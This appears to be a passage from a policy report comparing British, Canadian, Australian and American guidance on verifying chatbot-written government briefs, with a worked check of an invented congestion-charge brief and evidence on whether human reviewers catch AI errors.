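| Must a document disclose AI use? | No specific rule | No, but departments publish records of some tools | Yes, with the system and version | It depends on the agency |
| Do checks grow with the stakes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

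The guidance is weakest on the first question. Canada comes closest to a rule about references by advising staff not to use a chatbot as a search engine unless it provides sources they can verify. But its guide also lets staff check facts by having a knowledgeable colleague review them. That colleague could easily miss a nonexistent paper credited to a real expert, like those in Deloitte's Newfoundland plan.

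The AQuA Book separates four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. One person can hold several roles in a quick job, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. An individual must be accountable for each role, so an official who prompts a chatbot is the analyst, and a second chatbot asked to check the answer cannot be the assurer.

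Disclosure rules often apply to tools rather than documents. British departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, and Australian agencies publish statements about their general approach to AI, according to the APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. Ministers cannot tell from these records or statements whether a chatbot wrote a particular brief.

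Australia's Department of Finance has staff guidance on disclosing AI use, in two versions that IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* dates to March and April 2026. Staff must disclose AI use when the content significantly influences decisions, including policy decisions, or when no subject expert has reviewed it. They don't have to disclose routine drafting or summarising that a staff member has approved. A summary of the evidence on congestion charging could fit both the requirement and the exemption. The officials who edited South Africa's AI policy with ChatGPT could also have called their work routine drafting.

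Canada asks staff to name at least the system and version they used. Its own list of dos and don'ts includes a note that Copilot helped edit it, but the note omits the version.

The rules on records are less consistent. Under Canada's guide, drafting and research are likely to produce only "transitory" information, which staff may not need to document. In Britain, all analysis must have documentation, which should cover methods and checks. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, advice for British government analysts, strongly encourages approvers to complete quality logs for one-off work too, since such work often becomes evidence for important decisions.

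All four sets of rules require more care when more is at stake. The AQuA Book gives the most detail. It tells officials to consider how much harm an error could do, how heavily the decision relies on the analysis and whether the method is new. A chatbot's traffic forecast would call for extra care because the method is new, and for still more if it were the only forecast the official had.

### The missing rule for numbers

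None of the AI guidance specifies what to do with a figure that comes with no data or method. The AQuA Book's assumptions log comes closest to a rule. For each assumption, the analyst should record its effect and reliability, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The analyst would have to leave most of the entry blank for a percentage that a chatbot produced from its training alone.

The book's advice on AI is mostly about models that a department builds or buys to make the same kind of prediction repeatedly. It recommends testing the model on held-back data and watching for declining accuracy, but neither helps much with a single paragraph from a chatbot. Its suggestion to test a method against independent reference cases is more useful. New York's results could be one such case if they are newer than the model's training data.

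Canada's list of dos and don'ts warns staff against using generative AI for arithmetic. This was good advice for early chatbots, but it matters less now that chatbots can run code, and it could distract staff from the inputs. The longer guide tells staff not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". Taken literally, this would rule out any brief with a number in it, but the guide also allows staff to use generated content as evidence if they validate it.

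The Department for Transport's guidance includes a numerical rule for models of travel demand. Analysts must run "realism tests", in which they raise a cost and check whether the modelled demand responds plausibly. For fuel, the expected elasticity of car travel has long been between −0.25 and −0.35, so a 10% rise in fuel costs should reduce driving by about 3%. An official could ask a chatbot how much the same rise would reduce driving. An answer near 3% would prove little, because the chatbot may know the published range, but an answer of 15% would be a good reason to discard its forecast for a toll.

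Advice on using chatbots in transport is scarcer. *Application of Generative AI in the Public Sector*, a briefing by He, Davies and Oti-Sarpong from Loughborough and Cambridge universities, draws on trials of TraffEase, a tool that answers plain-language questions about traffic data, by Nottingham City Council and Transport for Greater Manchester. The briefing recommends rigorous manual testing and a log showing where the data in each answer came from. It has no official authority, and TraffEase deals with data that councils already collect, not with the effects of a charge they haven't introduced.

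### Checking a one-page brief

Suppose an official in an English city asks a chatbot for a brief on a £5 weekday charge for cars entering the centre. The city and its figures are invented. The brief makes six claims:

1. New York's charge cut traffic by 15%, according to the MTA's first evaluation.
2. A 2021 study of medium-sized European cities found that congestion charges did not harm shops.
3. About 80,000 cars enter the city centre each weekday.
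4. The charge would cut this number by 15%.
5. It would raise £85 million a year.
6. Traffic in the centre would move noticeably faster.

To check claim 1, the official opens the MTA's evaluation and looks for the number. The evaluation reports 11%. The 15% in the claim is what planners had forecast, so the citation is misattributed. Claim 4 is also in doubt, because it may use the same 15%.

For claim 2, a search for the exact title finds nothing, and the article isn't in the journal's table of contents. The official should delete the claim along with the reference, then look for real research on shops. If there is none on cities of this size, the official should state that in the brief.

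**Claim 3.** The council's latest traffic count contains the figure 80,000, but that covers all vehicles, and only 64,000 are cars. Someone who quickly checked that the number appears in the council's report would have missed this.

**Claims 4 and 5.** The chatbot didn't explain how it got the 15%, but the revenue is easy to reconstruct. If 15% of 80,000 cars stay away, 68,000 remain, and 68,000 × £5 × 250 weekdays is exactly £85 million. The arithmetic is right, but 80,000 is the wrong number of cars to start from.

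An analyst can replace both claims with a calculation that other people can repeat. Assume that a trip now costs £20, including the driver's time, and that the charge raises this to £25. These are the results for 64,000 cars with three elasticities of demand with respect to the whole cost of the trip:

| Elasticity | Fall in cars | Cars still entering | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 6.5% | 59,900 | £75 million |
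| −0.5 | 10.6% | 57,200 | £72 million |
| −0.8 | 16.3% | 53,500 | £67 million |

The brief's 15% is within the range, although it had no basis. The £85 million is well above the range because of the miscount. With 64,000 cars and the chatbot's 15%, revenue would be £68 million. If vans pay too, the analyst should add them separately, with their own charge and response.

Varying the assumptions also shows the official which ones are worth checking further. The traffic forecast depends heavily on the elasticity, while revenue depends more on the count, so a finance director should ask about the count first.

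To check claim 6, the official looks for evidence that it is wrong, perhaps by asking the chatbot in a new conversation which cities saw little improvement in speed. Weekday speeds in New York rose only slightly, which is reason enough to delete "noticeably faster".

A transport specialist who did not work on the brief should then read it with the calculation attached, because a specialist is most likely to spot what the brief leaves out, such as drivers who divert to the ring road or buses that are already full. A lawyer should confirm that the council has the power to introduce this scheme. The official should also save the original prompt and answer, with the model's name and version, the date and whether web search was on.

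The revised brief might predict that the charge would cut the number of cars by 6–16% and raise £67–75 million a year before exemptions and running costs. The brief should state that both ranges still depend on the assumed £20 trip.

Only some of these steps come from the guidance:

| Step | Basis in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Open each source and find the claim | Britain requires verification and Canada advises it; this method is an addition |
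| Trace each number to data and a method | Recommended in the AQuA Book, through logs of data and assumptions |
| Recompute it | Follows from the AQuA Book's principle that analysis should be repeatable |
| Vary the assumptions | Recommended in the AQuA Book as part of handling uncertainty |
| Seek contrary evidence | An addition, though the AQuA Book asks for balance and challenge |
| Have a specialist review it | The AQuA Book requires an independent reviewer and recommends experts for complex work |
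| Record the model and version | Canada advises disclosing both |
| Record the prompt | An addition |

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

These checks work only if reviewers are willing to disagree with a well-written document. Canada's guide warns of automation bias and advises staff to form their own views before asking a chatbot for ideas. Experimental evidence on how readily people defer to AI is mixed.

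*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with civil servants. In it, 1,345 Dutch civil servants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm. This is fairly reassuring, but the experiment only compared the two sources, so it doesn't show how often people would catch a mistake in either. The participants may also have been unusually wary, because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to look for fraud in childcare benefits.

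An experiment with business consultants is closer to the planner's situation, and its results are worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), consultants had to advise a company by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, a task designed to be one that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of those working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those using GPT-4. Among the GPT-4 users, those given a short introduction to the tool did no better than the rest. A current model would probably solve this task, but consultants could just as easily accept its mistakes on a harder one.

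This is a reason not to expect too much from training alone. According to Lloyd, more than 221,000 British civil servants took part in an AI learning programme between October 2025 and February 2026. She did not say in her answer whether they became better at finding errors.

Government trials have usually measured time saved and user satisfaction. In a British trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, participants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's smaller evaluation was more informative because it also observed people doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. An average time saving across all tasks would have hidden this weakness in data analysis, which traffic forecasts need. The tool has improved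 since then.

Departments could test how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. The AQuA Book describes training sessions at the UK's energy department in which staff examine a sabotaged analytical model. The same exercise would work with a generated brief. If staff found every invented reference but missed that a count of vehicles had been mislabelled as a count of cars, the department would know what to teach next.

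Two reviewers working separately can also give a rough idea of how many errors remain in a real document. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with eight in common. Together they have found 14. The second reviewer caught eight of the first one's 12, or two thirds, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 errors are also about two thirds of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

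About one error would then remain. This is likely to be an underestimate, because reviewers tend to miss the same things.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

One objection to careful checking is that it removes the point of using a chatbot. An official might need six hours to research and write a brief alone. With a chatbot, the draft might take ten minutes, opening the sources an hour, reconstructing the numbers two hours, and looking for contrary evidence another hour, for a saving of less than two hours. If several references are false and the official has to start the research again, the chatbot may save no time.

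This sum excludes the independent review because a brief written by hand needs one too. The extra work is the author's own checking, since someone who starts with a generated brief has to go back and read the studies they would have read before writing one by hand.

Defenders of chatbots can argue that most official writing needs far less checking than this. An invitation to a meeting needs only a glance, and the AQuA Book discourages spending months on simple analysis that will have little influence. But for important documents, checking takes little time compared with fixing a mistake. If there is a one in ten chance of an error that would take 100 staff hours to fix, four hours of checking are worthwhile even if they prevent only half of such errors. South Africa's false references delayed a national policy by about a year.

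Officials can also make checking quicker. They can give the chatbot a set of documents they trust and ask it to cite the page for each claim, so they can find each passage in seconds. They can start with the claims that matter most to the decision and discard the brief if the first few claims fail the check.

For numerical estimates, though, the objection is largely right. To check the 15%, the analyst needed a count of cars, the cost of a trip and a plausible range of elasticities. Once the analyst had these, the chatbot's figure was no longer needed. Ascher advises American agencies not to use a model's output when checking it takes as much work as doing the analysis, and that advice applies here. The chatbot can still save time by finding candidate studies, writing the code for the table and drafting the text around it.

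Sometimes a minister wants an answer within the hour. The AQuA Book allows for urgent work, but an analyst who didn't have time for the checks should say so when stating the analysis's limitations. An hour is enough to open the MTA's evaluation and find the council's traffic count. The official can then leave out the 15% and tell the minister that a forecast will take longer.
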